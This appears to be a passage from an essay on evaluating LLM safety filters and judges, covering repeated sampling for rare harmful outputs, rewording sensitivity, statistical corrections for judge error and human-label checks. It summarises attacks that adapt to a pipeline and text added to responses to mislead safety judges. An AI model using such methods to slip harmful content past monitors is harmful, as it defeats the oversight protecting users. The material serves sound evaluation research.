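A perfect judge would still miss rare failures if the tester ran each item only once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one response to each and always chose the most likely next token. When it gave 10,000 responses to each request with normal randomness, at least one response was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share of requests that produced a harmful response rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

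If each response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a single attempt will almost certainly look safe, but 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will wrongly flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never writes anything harmful. Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT as their judge, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rejected most of StrongREJECT's flags. Many of those flags came from jailbreaks, so the conditions were different, but the true figure for Llama could be well below 74%.

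Writing 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper estimate. They alter the model so that it produces harmful text more often, then reduce the weight of each response to compensate:

Estimated risk = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Testers can estimate how often a model writes harmful responses by sampling from an altered version of it. Each response the judge labels harmful counts as the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the altered model would, and all other responses count as 0. If the altered model is 500 times as likely to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as 1/500. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses for similar accuracy. A tester could in principle use it to estimate how often a rewriter leaves harm behind, but would need access to the rewriter's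 weights.

The estimates also depend on how a request is worded. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the Phi-4 model, it was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the worst rewording. Estimates as small as the first are very rough, but testing only the original wording would not have revealed the higher probability.

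*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports a similar result for 370 harmful requests, each in five forms, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. No form was consistently the most dangerous. But for 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, the model responded safely to the standard wording and unsafely to at least one other form.

To check whether this was luck, the researchers sent two of the models the standard wording five times, with randomness at its lowest setting. No request that had first received a safe response received an unsafe one. Judge error could still explain part of the effect, because the four other forms gave the judge four more chances to flag a harmless response. Wrongly flagging 1% of harmless responses could alone add up to 4 percentage points. An annotator who labelled 185 responses without seeing the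 judge's verdicts mostly agreed with them (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), so judge error probably isn't the whole explanation.

Both studies varied the requests or repeated the model's attempts. Neither passed a fixed set of harmful outputs through later stages, so their percentages don't apply to filters or rewriters. The sampling problem also affects any stage that involves randomness. Suppose that 3 of 300 harmful texts survive a rewriting stage. The same three might survive every time, or every text might have a 1% chance of surviving. Running the stage again would help to distinguish these cases. If the same three survive, the operator can look for what they have in common. If survival is random, someone who submits any harmful text often enough will probably get it through.

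### Attackers who adapt

A good score on a fixed test may not hold against attackers, who look for texts that get through and can learn from each failed attempt. One pipeline held standard attacks to a 0% success rate, but an attack designed for it succeeded in 71% of cases. Fixed tests are still useful for comparing versions of a pipeline or estimating harm in ordinary traffic.

Attackers can target the judge too. Eiras and colleagues added text to the responses to mislead the judges, while leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard was the most accurate judge of the original responses, but it missed all 50 harmful ones in two of the three versions of this test. HarmBench's judge, which had the largest increase in misses on the stories, was the least affected. So a judge that performs well on ordinary rewriting may still do badly against deliberate manipulation.

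Adaptive tests can also make a pipeline look worse than it is. An attack that tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever the judge flags will collect many of the judge's false positives. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged responses that people considered harmful. For example, if an attack has a reported success rate of 90% but people consider only a fifth of the flagged responses harmful, the corrected rate is 18%. In one comparison on a small Gemma model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

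### Controls for measurement error

The most direct way to check a judge is to have people label a sample of the texts that come out of each stage. The annotators shouldn't know which stage a text came from or what the judge decided, and they should receive texts from different stages in random order. Blinding can't be complete, because a text's form can reveal its stage, as when the text has been turned into a story. But it can keep annotators from assuming that a text is safe because it passed through a safety rewriter.

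*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a similar check on GPT-4o-mini, the judge used to measure the effects of safety training. Two of the researchers labelled 200 responses without knowing which model or training method had produced them or how any automatic judge had labelled them. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs 93% of the time.

That sounds reassuring, but the sample contained 100 responses that the judge had labelled safe and 100 that it had labelled unsafe, and people found 112 of the 200 unsafe. If the judge's verdicts had stayed the same, it must have missed 13 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged one safe response. In a larger set where it labelled 10% of responses unsafe, the true share would then be

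0.90 × 13% + 0.10 × 99% ≈ 22%

which is more than double the reported rate. The effect of a judge's errors depends on how common each verdict is, so a tester should report misses and false positives separately instead of a single figure for agreement.

People make mistakes in labeling too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when a judge is tested against such labels, its error rates measure its agreement with the annotators, not its accuracy. Having at least two people label the same texts gives some idea of how large this problem is, though they may make the same mistakes.

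Using several judges is an easy way to decide which texts annotators should read first, since disagreement often marks a difficult case. But annotators also need to read a random sample of the texts on which all the judges agree, because otherwise a tester would never discover harm that every judge misses.

Human labels also make it possible to correct a judge's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula, which medical researchers have long applied to imperfect diagnostic tests:

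Corrected harmful rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful texts that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless texts that it passes. The formula works only if these two rates are the same for the human-labelled sample as for the texts in the test, though the share of harmful texts can differ between the two.

The story experiment shows why a tester has to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity after each stage. Half of the texts were harmful before and after the rewrite, and HarmBench's judge flagged 39% of the stories. On the original responses, the judge's sensitivity was 88% and its specificity 78%. Putting those rates into the formula gives a harmful rate of 26%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 39%. On the stories, its sensitivity was 64% and its specificity 86%, which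 give the correct harmful rate of 50%.

Even a filter that changes no text can alter the judge's error rates, because the harmful texts that get past it may be harder to recognise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one agent to another. It recommends correcting results only when the human-labelled sample covers the kind of text being judged, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values.

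*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains that testing more texts doesn't correct for a judge's errors. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms of a comparison, its errors only shrink the measured difference. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, for example, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8.5. If the error rates differ between the arms, the judge can create a difference where none exists, and a larger test will make the false result look more certain.

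The correction also needs many human labels. If the judge's error rates are estimated from only 50 harmful and 50 harmless stories, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 67% for the harmful rate in this example, however many texts the judge labels.

Using the human labels alone is sometimes better. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, when half the texts are harmful and the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless texts, the correction gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. At a harmful rate of 2.4%, the exposure that Hu and colleagues measured, the judge would have to be right about 98% of the time.

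Finally, the tester should repeat the runs. Sending the same text to the judge more than once shows how much its verdicts vary by chance, and doing the same with the stage shows how much its output varies. It is also worth repeating the whole test with other models, because the hidden effect of clean-looking summaries was only about a tenth as large when Wang and colleagues switched to a second model.
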